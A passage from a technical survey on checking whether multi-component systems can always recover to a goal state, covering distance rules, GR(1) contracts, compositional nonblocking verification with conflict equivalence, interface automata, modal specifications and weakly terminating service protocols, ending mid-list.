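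A component's distance to its own goal isn't always the right number to use. When the pump is jammed and the technician is away, recovery starts with the technician's return. But Away is an acceptable state for the technician, at distance 0, so returning doesn't lower the sum. The rule works if Away is given the number 1, with 1 for Jammed and Running and 0 for the other states that can occur. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the numbers being distances. But whoever chooses the technician's numbers now has to know that the pump may need the technician.

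For some recoverable systems, no choice of numbers works. Suppose a pond fills while its drain valve is closed and empties while the valve is open, and the goal is a normal level with the valve in either position. If the pond is too full and the valve is closed, the only useful step is to open the valve, so Open needs a lower number than Closed. If the pond is too low and the valve is open, the only useful step is to close it, which requires the opposite order. An engineer would have to treat the pond and valve as one component, with a number for each combination of their states.

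Checking proposed numbers is probably easier than deciding recoverability from scratch. A single joint state with no lowering step refutes them, and a computer can check a suggested state quickly. Deciding whether such a state exists among all combinations of component states is therefore in NP, whereas deciding recoverability in general is PSPACE-complete. Some combinations, such as two robots holding the same tool, are unreachable, and a safety contract can rule them out first.

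The condition is a safety property because it requires that, at every moment, the system is either in a goal state or has a lowering step available. The contract rule for safety can therefore prove it, provided that each component's output includes which events it can currently take part in and how much each would change the component's number. A robot's output, for example, must include what it could do next as well as what it has done. A check inside each component must also confirm that the events it lists are possible. The rule may still fail to prove the condition if the guarantees are too weak to link the components' states.

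### What current tools can compute

Most software for temporal contracts checks contracts that a designer has already written. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) surveys such tools: OCRA checks that the components' contracts imply the contract of the whole system, AGREE verifies models of a system's architecture against such contracts, and CHASE looks for inconsistencies among requirements. Pacti, an open-source platform, can also compute new contracts. It can derive a contract for the composition of two components from their individual contracts. It can also derive a contract for a missing component, called the quotient, from a target for the whole system and the contract of an existing component. Until recently, Pacti's contracts couldn't refer to time.

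Narter and colleagues extend it to contracts in Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1). A GR(1) assumption or guarantee can combine conditions that must hold at the start, at every step, or infinitely often. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL, the logic of single runs, and it supports efficient algorithms.

The hard part is removing internal variables, such as the signals between two components, which shouldn't appear in the contract for the whole. The exact result sometimes has no GR(1) form. For instance, removing a variable can turn a condition about what happens infinitely often into "from some time on, s always holds", which GR(1) cannot express. Narter and colleagues therefore compute conservative approximations, whose assumptions may be stronger than necessary and whose guarantees may be weaker than what is true. They found no unsound result in 16,000 checks on random cases. In nontrivial cases,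 the method for strengthening conditions gave the exact answer 35.3% of the time, and the method for weakening them did so 78.6%.

Running time depends mostly on how many variables the tool has to remove. In one family of Boolean problems, going from two variables to six raised the time from 0.06 to 27 seconds, and eight variables took more than ten minutes. Adding "infinitely often" conditions increases the time much less, since it grows only linearly with their number.

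The case study is an emergency braking system. A supervisor chooses a speed command from the distance to an obstacle, and the vehicle follows it to within half a metre per second. Neither contract required the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever no warning is active, but their composition did. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor may command less than 2 metres per second while in its moving mode, which violates the vehicle's assumption. Separate checks miss this kind of mismatch. Pacti computed the composition and a quotient in a median time of under a second.

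The case study also includes guarantees about progress. The supervisor assumes that the road is clear infinitely often and guarantees that it will command motion infinitely often. The vehicle assumes this guarantee, and the dependence runs only one way, so the reasoning is not circular. Even so, when Narter and colleagues add a third component that predicts the remaining distance, the computed contract for all three contains no "infinitely often" guarantee. A separate check in Pacti, which compared the supervisor and vehicle with a target contract, did confirm that the two together keep making progress.

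When guarantees are circular, the composition formula gives a correct but unhelpful result. Suppose each of two components guarantees to release its tool infinitely often if the other does. The formula then guarantees only that both do so or neither does. The 2015 paper on GR(1) contracts avoids this problem at the design stage by constructing contracts whose liveness goals can depend on one another but never in a circle.

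None of this covers recoverability directly, because GR(1), like LTL as a whole, cannot express "can reach". An engineer can specify that the system returns to its goal infinitely often, but this requires recovery to be inevitable, not just possible. For the pump, it also needs an extra assumption, for example that the pump is infinitely often not jammed. The contract is then easy to satisfy, but satisfying it does not show that a jam can be cleared.

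The distance rule offers a way round this in principle. A GR(1) contract can include the condition that every state either is a goal or has a lowering step available, because this is a condition on each step of a run. Engineers would have to supply the numbers and add the possible next events to each component's outputs. Those outputs would be internal variables of the composition, and removing such variables is the most demanding part of the computation.

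## Checking industrial control models by simplifying one component at a time

Contracts describe what a component does at its boundary, and most omit whether the component can still reach its goal. Control engineers have a method that keeps this information. A program starts with a full model of every component, replaces each model with a smaller one that makes no difference to recovery, combines a few of the smaller models, and simplifies the result. Such programs have determined within seconds whether models of factories and car electronics with billions of joint states can always recover. The method depends on defining precisely when a smaller model makes no difference to recovery.

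### When one component can stand in for another

Two components G and H are conflict equivalent if either can replace the other in any system without changing whether the system is recoverable. Formally, for every component T, the composition G ‖ T is recoverable exactly when H ‖ T is. T stands for the rest of the system, which may consist of many components.

No broader relation would allow safe replacement in every system. If G and H are not conflict equivalent, some T gets stuck with one of them but not with the other, so swapping them changes the answer with that T. Composition also preserves conflict equivalence. If G and H are conflict equivalent, then so are G ‖ K and H ‖ K for any component K, because K can count as part of the rest of the system. A program can therefore make thousands of replacements in a row without changing the final answer. Pilbrow and Malik credit these results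 to Malik, Streader and Reeves.

The idea comes from a theory that compares processes by testing them. As Cacciagrano, Corradini and Palamidessi (2009) explain in *Explicit Fairness in Testing Semantics*, a test is another process that runs alongside the first and can signal success. A process passes a "must" test if every complete run signals success. It passes a "fair" or "should" test if success stays reachable at every point of every run, which is the property AG EF success. In conflict equivalence, T is the test, and success means that T and the component are in goal states at the same time.

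Must-testing is the wrong basis for recoverability. If success means a jammed pump returns to Ready, the original pump and the one that nobody can unjam both fail the must test, while only the original passes the fair test. But a fair test establishes only that success remains possible. Cacciagrano and colleagues prove, for a formal language of communicating processes, that a process can pass a fair test and still have a run that never succeeds, even if every action that is possible infinitely often eventually happens.

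Relations based on runs or deadlocks cannot distinguish the two job servers, which have the same runs and, with the extra state Paused, the same failures. A customer who polls until the job is done never deadlocks with either server, but with the faulty one the customer may poll forever after "done" has become impossible.

Observation equivalence, by contrast, keeps many distinctions that never affect recovery. It treats two states as equal only if each can match the other's moves, step by step, and arrive in states that are again equal. Flordal and Malik, in *Modular Nonblocking Verification Using Conflict Equivalence*, note that observation equivalent components are always conflict equivalent, so this relation is safe to use, and fast algorithms exist for it.

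Flordal and Malik also describe exactly what a component's model has to preserve, which is a set of pairs (s, C), where s is a sequence of events and C is a set of ways to finish. A pair means that if the surroundings allow s and never get stuck with the component, they must allow at least one of the ways in C after s. Two components are conflict equivalent exactly when they have the same pairs. For robot 1 at the bench, one such s is "take A", and every way to finish begins with taking B and releasing both tools. Robot 2 allows none of these once it holds B.

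### The algorithm at the robots' bench

Flordal and Malik published their algorithm in 2006. It repeats four steps:

1. Find the events that only one component uses, and turn them into silent steps, which have no name and which no other component can prevent.
2. Simplify each component with rules that preserve conflict equivalence.
3. Choose a few components, preferably ones that share events with nobody else, and replace them with their composition.
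4. Return to step 1, until the remaining model is small enough to check directly.

Suppose the program composes robot 1 with the two tools. Robot 2 isn't part of this assembly, so in the model it can take any free tool at any time, and release both tools once it has both. The assembly has seven reachable states. In three of them robot 2 holds nothing, and robot 1's steps cycle through these three. Only the assembly now uses those steps, so they become silent and the program merges the three states into one.

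Now suppose robot 2 takes B while A is free. There is still a way back to the goal, since robot 2 could take A, finish its job and release both tools. But robot 1 may silently take A first, and then neither robot can move. Nothing outside the assembly can prevent this, so the program counts the state as stuck already. Four states remain:

- **Free** is the goal state. Robot 2 can take A, which leads to Has A, or take B, which leads to Stuck.
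- **Has A** allows robot 2 to take B, which leads to Has both.
- **Has both** allows robot 2 to release the tools, which leads back to Free.
- **Stuck** allows nothing.

This small model contains everything that robot 1 and the tools require of another robot. The other robot can reach Stuck if it takes B first, but not if it takes A first. The calculation has therefore produced the rule about a common order without anyone specifying it. If robot 1 can put A back, the same steps produce a model without a stuck state, so robot 2 may take the tools in either order.

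### Three rules for removing states

Merging states that silent steps connect in a cycle is a special case of observation equivalence. Three other rules simplify models beyond what observation equivalence allows. Two of them apply only to states with the same entrances, meaning that the same events lead to both from the same earlier states.

**The active events rule** merges two states with the same entrances if the same events are possible in both. Suppose a parcel sorter scans a parcel and then goes to either Left or Right, and nothing outside can influence which. The only possible event in both states is "push", which sends the parcel to a customer from Left and back to its sender from Right. Observation equivalence does not merge Left and Right, because their pushes lead to different places. The active events rule does, because it makes no difference to recovery whether the choice happens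 before the push or during it. Either way, the surroundings have to allow the push and then cope with both outcomes. The possible events must match because, if Right allowed only "pull", surroundings that never pull would get stuck there, but the merged state would always let them push, which would hide the fault.

**The silent continuation rule** merges two states with the same entrances if each has a silent step that leads towards a state without silent steps. Suppose inserting a card takes a payment terminal to either Fast, which allows "tap", or Slow, which allows "enter code". In both states the terminal may silently time out, after which it accepts only a signature. The surroundings can't rely on either event, because the terminal may time out first. They must therefore be able to finish with a signature, and if they can, neither Fast nor Slow can prevent them from finishing. The program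 can therefore replace the two with one state that allows both events and the timeout.

**The certain conflicts rule** removes everything that can happen after a mistake that no surroundings can repair. Suppose a hatch jams when someone pushes it, and the only possible next step is a second push, which may free the hatch or permanently break its hinge. If the surroundings allow the second push, the hinge may break, and if they forbid it, the hatch stays jammed. The system can therefore get stuck after the first push whatever the surroundings do, so a single stuck state can replace all the states that follow that push. In terms of the pairs (s, C), the set C for "push" is empty. The first push remains in the model because surroundings that never push the hatch are safe with it, like the controller that never sent the drill into reverse.

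Pilbrow and Malik note that finding all such states can take exponential time. Their program uses a faster version of the rule, which checks for silent steps into stuck states. It would detect the problem at the robots' bench but miss the one with the hatch, since "push" is not silent.

The rules don't always find the smallest possible model. Flordal and Malik knew of no algorithm that does, and the smallest model need not be unique. They give an example of three conflict-equivalent components that have six states each but different structures, and none of them has a smaller equivalent. Using a larger model than necessary slows the check, but the result is still correct.

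### Cars, factories and a thousand philosophers

Flordal and Malik implemented the algorithm in Supremica, a program for modelling and checking systems that move from state to state through events. They tested it on models from industry and research, using a desktop computer with 512 megabytes of memory. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Components | Joint states | States in the largest intermediate model | Time | Verdict |
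|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central locking of a BMW car | 65 | 4.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1,897 | 5.0 s | recoverable |
| A variant of the central locking | 64 | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 11 | 0.13 s | can get stuck |
| AIP, an automated manufacturing system | 117 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1,050 | 6.2 s | recoverable |
| 1,024 dining philosophers | 2,048 | 8.5 × 10⁶⁷⁴ | 35 | 41 s | can get stuck |
| Production line with 512 cells | 2,560 | 5.8 × 10⁹²⁴ | 24 | 3.3 min | recoverable |

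The dining philosophers problem is another form of the ring of robots, with philosophers seated round a table and one fork between each pair of neighbours. The result was therefore expected, but the program reached it without building a model of more than 35 states, while the full system has about 10⁶⁷⁵. The program didn't use the fact that all the philosophers are alike.

Part of the explanation is probably the shape of the table. However long a chain of neighbouring philosophers is, it shares forks with the others only at its two ends. Everything in the middle becomes silent, so the simplified chain need not grow. The program failed to find this pattern with the usual way of choosing what to compose next, so Flordal and Malik used another, which always includes the component with the most states.

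They describe the growth in time for such regular models as linear in the number of subsystems. Their figures only partly support this. Doubling the number of philosophers multiplied the time by about 2.5. For the production line, doubling from 128 cells to 256 multiplied it by 5, and doubling again to 512 multiplied it by nearly 7, although the largest intermediate model stayed at 24 states. This growth is still negligible compared with the growth in the number of joint states, which rose from about 10²³¹ to 10⁹²⁴.

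The industrial models are better evidence because they lack this regularity. Observation equivalence gave the largest reduction for most of them. The three other rules never applied to one small manufacturing model but were very useful for a closely related one. Faulty models were often much faster to check than sound ones because the program can stop as soon as an intermediate model has no goal states left.

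In a later version, *Compositional Verification in Supervisory Control* (2009), Flordal and Malik also check safety properties by translating them into questions about recoverability, so one method can cover both kinds of requirement.

### Using facts about the other components

Conflict equivalence protects the verdict in every possible system, which is more than a program needs when it has a particular system in front of it. Pilbrow and Malik allow further simplifications by looking at how the other components use each shared event. They consider four kinds of event:

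- **An always enabled event** is one that the other components never prevent. The program can treat it like a silent step in the silent continuation and certain conflicts rules. It can't simply hide the event, though, because the other components may change state when it happens.
- **A selfloop-only event** never changes the state of any other component. Polling the job server is an example if the customer just keeps waiting. The program can add or remove steps with this event wherever they leave the component's own state unchanged.
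- **A failing event** always takes some other component to a stuck state. The program can redirect it to a stuck state in every component.
- **A blocked event** is one that some other component never allows. The program can delete it everywhere. The drill's controller never allows full-speed reverse, so this removes the drill's trap.

The program finds these events by examining each component separately, without needing the joint states. An event counts as always enabled or selfloop-only if it is so in every other component, while a single component is enough to make an event failing or blocked.

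Pilbrow and Malik tested 26 models. All those with a known number of joint states had at least 50 million. The program abandoned any composition of a few components that exceeded 100,000 states and tried another. It stopped without an answer if more than 100 million states remained for the final check.

The clearest success was PROFIsafe, a communication protocol for industrial equipment. The largest version has 94 components. Without facts about the other components, the program exceeded the final limit. With information about selfloop-only events, it took 16.3 seconds and left 58 states to check at the end. Using information about all four kinds of event, it took 61.5 seconds and left 300,735 states. More information can slow the program because a different simplification may lead it to compose different components next, which may be a worse choice.

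Pilbrow and Malik say that their method can verify the large PROFIsafe models only by using information about selfloop-only events. In 2013, however, Malik and Leduc's *Compositional Nonblocking Verification Using Generalised Nonblocking Abstractions* reported six attempts to verify the same PROFIsafe version, with different rules and different ways of choosing what to compose. Five succeeded without this information, in 33.5 to 114 seconds. The information seems to have made the problem easier for one way of choosing components, but it wasn't necessary.

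Malik and Leduc designed their rules for a broader property, which requires a way to the goal only from selected states. Ordinary recoverability is the special case in which every state is selected. Their example is a software function that should be able to return either "true" or "false". Once the function is set to return "true", it can no longer return "false", so an ordinary recoverability check would report a fault, even though both answers only need to be possible immediately after the call. Malik and Leduc's rules often simplified ordinary recoverability problems better than the older rules did.

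The order of composition matters a great deal. Pilbrow and Malik tried eight ways of choosing it, each with all four kinds of event. The table shows how many states remained for the final check.

| Model | Joint states | Fewest left | Most left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROFIsafe, largest version | not known | 58 | over 100 million |
| Tourist information system | 2.27 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 4,441,616 |
| AIP, an early version | 1.02 × 10¹⁰ | 0 | 17,001,582 |
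| AIP, detailed version, 3 pallets | 6.88 × 10⁸ | 1,079,062 | 2,887,502 |
| AIP, detailed version, 24 pallets | 1.83 × 10¹³ | 8,091,884 | 31,369,178 |

A zero means that the program reached a verdict without a final check. The early AIP version looked difficult only because of a poor order. Other orders cut its remaining states from 17 million to zero and its running time from 53 seconds to under 3. No single order was best for all models, and an engineer can't easily tell in advance which one to use. Only three of the eight orders solved every problem within the limits.

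For the detailed AIP models, by contrast, every order left at least a million states. Information about the other components' events made no difference to the number left under the standard order. A plausible reason is that so many components share so many events that few steps ever become silent. The program still finished in under a minute. Even the least effective order cut the 24-pallet model to about 31 million states, roughly one for every 580,000 in the original. With larger versions, the remaining states may no longer fit in memory.

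### Components that share variables

Engineers often describe a system with variables, such as the number of parts in a buffer. For the two vehicles at the depot, a variable "fuel" could range from 0 to 5, and driving home would have the formula "fuel ≥ 3 and fuel′ = fuel − 3", where fuel′ is the new value. These models are called extended finite-state machines. A program can translate them into ordinary components by creating an event for each combination of values that satisfies a formula, but the number of events can become enormous.

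*An Algorithm for Compositional Nonblocking Verification of Extended Finite-State Machines* (Mohajerani, Malik and Fabian, 2014) avoids most of this translation. The program it describes treats each formula as an event name, and a formula that is always true as a silent step. It can then apply the rules for ordinary components without listing the variables' values. When only one component uses a variable, the program removes the variable and splits that component's states according to the variable's possible values. This adds states, but it often simplifies the formulas enough to allow new mergers. In a small example with two variables, the program reduces a component from six states to four.

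Mohajerani and colleagues compared the program with two others. One translated the model into ordinary components and simplified those. The other explored all joint states with binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large sets of states.

Mohajerani and colleagues first tested a production line whose cells can send a faulty workpiece back for another round, up to four rounds. The decision diagrams could not handle more than two cells. The method with ordinary components was faster than the new method up to about 180 cells, but its running time grew with the square of the number of cells, while the new method's grew linearly. Mohajerani and colleagues attribute the quadratic growth to how the older program chooses what to compose, which may also explain part of the slowdown on Flordal and Malik's production line. When they removed the machine that unloads finished workpieces, so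 that the line could get stuck, the new method was faster beyond 21 cells.

In the other test, three parallel production lines shared a series of buffers. Translation into ordinary components soon failed as the buffers' capacity increased, because the number of events grew with the square of the capacity. The decision diagrams worked with larger buffers but not with more of them, while the new method worked in both cases. The tests covered only two models, both with a regular structure, so they provide little evidence about irregular systems.

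The number of components matters less than how many of them use the same event or variable. The program can remove "fuel" only when a single component uses it. If twenty vehicles draw on one tank, the program has to compose all twenty before it can remove the variable, although it can simplify each vehicle beforehand. This problem doesn't arise with the philosophers because only two of them use each fork.

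### An exact verdict without certificates for the parts

When a system is small enough for the method to finish, the method reports that it is recoverable if and only if it is. The distance rule and most contracts, by contrast, can fail to certify a recoverable system. The worst-case results still apply, so the simplifications cannot make every system small enough for the method to finish.

The drawback is that the method gives no verdict on individual components. The four-state model of robot 1 and the tools contains a stuck state, but that does not make the assembly faulty. It is safe with a robot that takes A first and unsafe with one that takes B first. The program then composes this model with others and reaches one verdict on the complete system.

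An intermediate model can still be useful outside that system. If the program has used only conflict equivalence, the smaller model can replace the original in any system whose other components don't use the events it hides. A supplier could publish it instead of the full design. An engineer who replaces a component with a conflict equivalent one doesn't need to check the system again.

Pilbrow and Malik's additional simplifications don't carry over as easily. They depend on facts such as "no other component ever prevents this event", which a new component anywhere in the system may make false. These facts resemble the assumptions in a contract. Someone who recorded them could check a new component against them separately, and repeat the simplification only where one of them no longer holds.

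When a system can get stuck, Malik and Leduc's program traces the fault back through all the simplifications and produces a path in the original model, which an engineer can replay. The program produces no such path when it finds that a system can always recover, so an auditor has to repeat the simplifications, check each one, or trust the program.

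## What interface theories record about the parts of a service protocol

The programs that simplify one component at a time start from a full model of every component. A company that offers a service over the internet may not want to publish such a model, and it doesn't know in advance who its customers will be. Interface theories define descriptions that the company can publish instead, which let strangers check whether their own programs will work with the service. Many of these theories only rule out unexpected messages or deadlock, but two programs can avoid both and still never finish.

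### A deal that never closes

A buyer pays a deposit only after getting a discount, and a seller gives a discount only after getting a deposit. Meanwhile, they exchange offers and counter-offers. Each has four states:

| Buyer's state | Possible steps | Seller's state | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | send an offer, go to Waiting | Listening | receive an offer, go to Replying; or receive a deposit, go to Paid |
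| Waiting | receive a counter-offer, go to Ready; or receive a discount, go to Discounted | Replying | send a counter-offer, go to Listening |
| Discounted | send a deposit, go to Done | Paid | send a discount, go to Done |
| Done | none | Done | none |

The goal is for both the buyer and the seller to be Done. The buyer can finish with a seller that answers the first offer with a discount and then waits for the deposit, and the seller can finish with a buyer that pays first. But together, they only alternate between (Ready, Listening) and (Waiting, Replying). Both joint states are stuck, even though the two keep exchanging messages.

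### Interface automata

Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced interface automata in 2001. An interface automaton is a component whose events are divided into inputs, outputs and internal steps. It doesn't have to accept every input in every state. If the buyer can't receive a discount while it is Ready, its interface includes the assumption that nobody will send one then.

An error state is a joint state in which one component can send a message that the other cannot receive. For example, (Discounted, Replying) is an error state because the buyer can send a deposit and the seller cannot receive it. The buyer and seller never reach this state. In (Ready, Listening), the only possible message is an offer, which the seller can receive. In (Waiting, Replying), the only possible message is a counter-offer, which the buyer can receive. The two components are compatible because every message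 they send can be received.

Components can be compatible even if some of their error states are reachable. Suppose a warehouse can tell the seller that an item is out of stock, and the seller then sends a cancellation, which the buyer cannot receive. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) defines a joint state as incompatible if the components can get from it to an error state using only their own outputs and internal steps. Composition deletes all incompatible states and the steps into them. Here it deletes the state after "out of stock", so the combined interface no longer accepts that message. The buyer and seller still count as compatible, provided the warehouse never sends it.

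This approach is optimistic because it accepts two components if at least one environment keeps them from reaching an error. A pessimistic version would reject the buyer and seller because the warehouse might cause an error.

The optimistic test is easy to pass. *The Quotient in Preorder Theories* (2020) defines a legal environment for two components as one in which they never reach an error state. If any environment is legal, then one that accepts every message and sends none is also legal, because the errors that remain after the deletion all require a message from outside. The test therefore doesn't check whether the environment gives the components the help they need to finish.

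Replacing a component can also leave another unable to finish. The theory lets a supplier replace a component with one that accepts at least the same inputs and sends at most the same outputs. For example, a seller that can answer an offer with either a discount or a counter-offer could be replaced by one that only makes counter-offers. The buyer never receives an unexpected message, but it can no longer finish.

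### Moves that a component must offer

Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen's modal transition systems, from 1988, can prohibit this replacement. They distinguish a component's "may" transitions, which an implementation is allowed to have, from its "must" transitions, which it is required to have. Every must transition is also a may transition. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) explains that a designer refines such a specification by removing may transitions or turning them into must transitions. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* describes a must transition as a "contractual guarantee" that every refinement of the state will have it.

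Suppose a specification says that a seller in the Replying state must be able to send a counter-offer and may be able to send a discount. The specification contains a path to a completed sale through the discount, but a supplier can satisfy the specification with a seller that never gives discounts. A path that uses a may transition shows only that some implementation can finish. If the discount is a must transition, every implementation can send it, although none has to choose it over another counter-offer.

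Under these definitions, when two components exchange messages directly, a shared event counts as a must step only if it is a must transition in both.

A derived rule is that every combination of implementations is recoverable if and only if, from every joint state reachable by may steps, some path of must steps leads to a joint goal state.

The condition is sufficient because any state the implementations can reach corresponds to a joint state that the specifications can reach by may steps. The condition guarantees a path of must steps from there to the goal, and the implementations have to include every step on it. The condition is also necessary. If one of these joint states has no such path, suppliers can build components with just enough may steps to get there and only must steps afterwards, and those components cannot reach the goal from there.

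The rule settles recoverability once for all implementations, but it still requires examining the joint states of the specifications, because checking each one separately isn't enough. Even if every transition of the original buyer and seller were a must transition, giving each specification a must path to Done from every state, the two could still get stuck waiting for each other. The buyer must accept a discount and the seller must accept a deposit, but neither has to send anything first. *Ensuring Reachability by Design* adds marked states (goal states) to modal specifications and defines ways of combining specifications that ensure reachability by construction.

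Modal specifications also cannot require at least one of several transitions without specifying which. Suppose a seller should be able to end the haggling with either a discount or a final refusal, and the buyer can finish after either. If both are may transitions, a supplier can leave out both, but if both are must transitions, the supplier has to include both when the buyer needs only one.

*Quotient of Acceptance Specifications under Reachability Constraints* (Verdier and Raclet, 2014) uses acceptance sets, which can express this requirement. An acceptance set lists the combinations of moves that an implementation may offer in a state. For example, it could permit a discount alone, a refusal alone, or both. If it also permits a counter-offer alone, so that the seller can haggle for a few rounds, a supplier might choose that option in every round. Each counter-offer is allowed on its own,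 so reachability constraints are needed to exclude repeating it forever.

Verdier and Raclet also define a quotient for these specifications, which, like the quotient of two contracts, describes a missing component. If the original seller is given and both parties should always be able to finish, the missing component is a buyer that can always still pay before it gets a discount. The tool *MAccS* implements operators for composing and decomposing specifications while ensuring some reachability properties. Most of the difficulty is then in agreeing on a specification of the whole system.

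### Operating guidelines

A seller could also publish instructions for its customers instead of a specification of itself. Massuthe, Reisig and Schmidt propose this in *An Operating Guideline Approach to the SOA* for service-oriented architecture (SOA), in which providers publish services, and requesters find them through a broker and connect to them. The instructions, called an operating guideline, describe every partner that the service works with.

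The theory models services as open Petri nets. A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. An open net also has interface places, which are message channels. When the buyer sends an offer, a token moves from Ready to Waiting and a new token appears in the offer channel, where it stays until the seller removes it. In interface automata, by contrast, the receiver has to be ready when the message is sent.

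Researchers in this field call recoverability weak termination. For services that exchange messages, the goal is an arrangement of tokens in which both parties have finished and no message is left in a channel.

An operating guideline is an automaton that describes the most permissive partner, with an annotation on each state. The guideline has to allow every move the partner makes, and the moves that the partner offers in each state have to satisfy the annotation. If each party waits for a reply before it sends again, a guideline for avoiding deadlock with the original seller looks like this:

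| State of the conversation | Moves the guideline allows | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | send an offer; send a deposit | offer at least one of these |
| Offer sent | receive a counter-offer, back to Start | be ready to receive it |
| Deposit sent | receive a discount, go to Finished | be ready to receive it |
| Finished | stop | none |

The guideline also allows a partner to be ready for messages that the seller won't send at that point, as the buyer is when it waits for a discount. The buyer satisfies the guideline because it always has an offer to make at Start and is ready for the reply after each offer. As the guideline predicts, the two never deadlock, but they also never finish.

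A stricter annotation would not solve this. If the annotation at Start required the partner to be able to pay, the guideline would reject a good customer that makes three offers and then pays.

No finite guideline of this kind describes exactly the partners with which this seller weakly terminates. Suppose one exists and has k states. It must accept a customer that makes more than k offers and then pays, because that customer can always finish. While this customer is making offers, the guideline must start two rounds in the same state. A customer that repeats the rounds in between forever offers only moves that the annotations have already accepted, so the guideline accepts this customer too, although it never pays.

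This argument depends on the seller's loop. If neither service has a loop, every run ends, so a pair that never deadlocks before the goal always reaches it. Massuthe and colleagues therefore use weak termination as their criterion for services without loops. Later guidelines cover any finite-state service, with or without loops, but they guarantee only that the partners avoid deadlock and never let more than a fixed number of messages pile up.

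Stahl and Wolf (2008), in *Covering Places and Transitions in Open Nets*, write that the existing guideline "only cared about deadlock freedom". Their extended version also requires that activities of the service chosen in advance can occur. If sending a discount is one of these activities, the extended guideline rejects the original buyer, because the seller never sends that buyer a discount.

The extended guideline is still weaker than weak termination, because it requires only that the discount is possible from the starting state, while weak termination requires that the goal is still possible from every reachable state. Suppose a buyer privately decides at the start whether to pay first or to insist on a discount. The pair never deadlocks, and a discount is possible because the buyer may decide to pay. But if the buyer decides to insist, it haggles forever.

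#### The size and cost of a guideline

Guidelines can be much larger than the services they describe. A partner sees only messages, so each state of the guideline corresponds to a set of situations the service might be in, including any messages still waiting. The seller has four states and uses four kinds of message. If each channel is either empty or holds one message, there are 4 × 2⁴ = 64 situations and up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 18 quintillion, nonempty sets of them. Few of these sets normally arise, and the simplified guideline above has only four states. In the worst case, though, the size grows exponentially with the number of situations, which grows exponentially with the number of channels.

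The tool Fiona computes guidelines for open nets. *Efficient Controllability Analysis of Open Nets* also uses it to decide whether a service has any suitable partner, and describes a reduced version of the graph needed for this check. Another program translates business processes written in WS-BPEL into open nets.

Once a provider has computed the guideline, checking a customer against it takes relatively little computation. A program follows the customer's moves through the guideline and checks the annotations, examining each pair of a customer state and a guideline state at most once. The customer does not need to see the provider's internal design.

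In *Guaranteeing weak termination in service discovery*, Wolf, Stahl and colleagues (2011) divide the work similarly but check weak termination itself. When a provider publishes a service, their method computes fragments of the state space in advance. When a customer looks for a service, a program assembles the joint state space from these fragments and checks it. The researchers report that this reduces computation during the search, when time matters most. The program still has to examine joint states for each combination of services, so the method does not check each part separately.

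### Building protocols that weakly terminate

Designers can avoid most of this checking by writing both sides of a protocol together. *A Component Framework where Port Compatibility Implies Weak Termination* (Bera, van Hee and colleagues, 2011) starts with one state machine for the whole conversation and assigns each step to one of the parties. Each party then gets a copy of the machine, and sends a message in its own steps and receives one in the others. Each party's resulting protocol is called a portnet.

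In an example protocol, a buyer makes an opening offer and a seller acknowledges it. The seller then sends either a counter-offer or a discount. After a counter-offer, the buyer makes a new offer and the seller chooses again. After a discount, the buyer pays the deposit and the seller sends a receipt.

The original buyer and seller could not have come from one such machine, because they disagree about whether the discount or the deposit comes first. But copying alone doesn't prevent every failure, so portnets must also satisfy two conditions:

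- **The choice property** requires all steps from the same state to belong to the same party. Otherwise, each party might choose a different branch before the other's message arrived. In this conversation, only the seller chooses between a counter-offer and a discount.
- **The leg property** requires messages in both directions on every path from a point where the conversation branches to a point where branches meet. The start counts as a branching point and the end as a meeting point. This keeps one party from completing a branch before the other has reacted. It is also why the seller acknowledges the opening offer, since the path from the start to the seller's choice would otherwise contain only a message from the buyer.

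Bera and colleagues prove that a seller and any number of buyers with matching portnets weakly terminate together. The seller returns to its starting state after each deal, and once it has started serving one buyer, the others cannot interfere.

The method extends to components that use other services while providing their own, such as a shop that orders from a wholesaler:

1. Draw a diagram showing which component uses which, and make sure that it contains no cycle.
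2. Design the protocol that each component offers, and swap sending and receiving to get the protocol for its users.
3. Make each component return to its start when it has finished a request.
4. Insert the protocols that a component uses into the one it offers, at places where it would otherwise hold a single state. Internal steps can go in the same way if they follow rules that preserve weak termination.
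5. Connect the components.

The resulting system always weakly terminates. Designers check each portnet and then the diagram, without having to list the joint states. However, if the shop buys from the wholesaler, the wholesaler cannot use a service of the shop, even indirectly. This restriction excludes systems in which each component waits for another in a circle, but probably also some circular systems that would work.

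Bera and colleagues apply the method to the navigation software of a mobile robot. An operator sends the robot a destination, and a navigation manager passes the destination to planners. The planners use a mapping system, which uses the laser scanner and position readings. The manager has five portnets, one for the service it offers and four for those it uses. The local planner sends speed commands in a loop until the robot arrives or the planner finds no valid command, then reports the outcome. Weak termination means that the software can always finish the request and accept another one. Reporting a failure also finishes the request, so weak termination doesn't guarantee that the robot can always reach its destination.

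Related work covers the Robot Operating System (ROS), a popular framework for building robot software from components. Bera and Willemse (2026), in *Constructing Weakly Terminating Interface Protocols*, summarise it as a method based on three common patterns of communication:

- In a remote procedure call, a client sends a request and gets a reply.
- In the goal-feedback-result pattern, a client sets a goal, receives progress reports and a result, and can cancel.
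- In publish-subscribe, a component sends data to all components that have subscribed to it.

Designers start from a system that weakly terminates and add one component at a time, together with the pattern through which it communicates. Each addition preserves weak termination, so designers don't have to recheck the whole system. The case study for this method was a robot called ROSE.

### Crossing messages and partial customers

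Bera and Willemse consider the conditions on portnets too limiting for practical use. Portnets don't allow both parties to act from the same state, which is often necessary, for example when a buyer may cancel just as the seller sends a discount. Portnets also don't allow the same message in two different places, so the buyer's opening offer and later offers need different names. And every customer has to implement the whole protocol, including services it will never use.

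Bera and Willemse relax all three restrictions. A customer may leave out messages that it would send, but it has to be ready for everything the seller might send in the states that remain. Both protocols must satisfy three new conditions:

- **Observable choices:** different steps from the same state have different labels, so the parties can tell from the messages which step occurred.
- **The diamond property:** if both parties can send from the same state, either message must still be possible after the other, and both orders must be able to lead to the same state. A cancellation and a discount may cross, for instance, if the deal ends up cancelled whichever came first.
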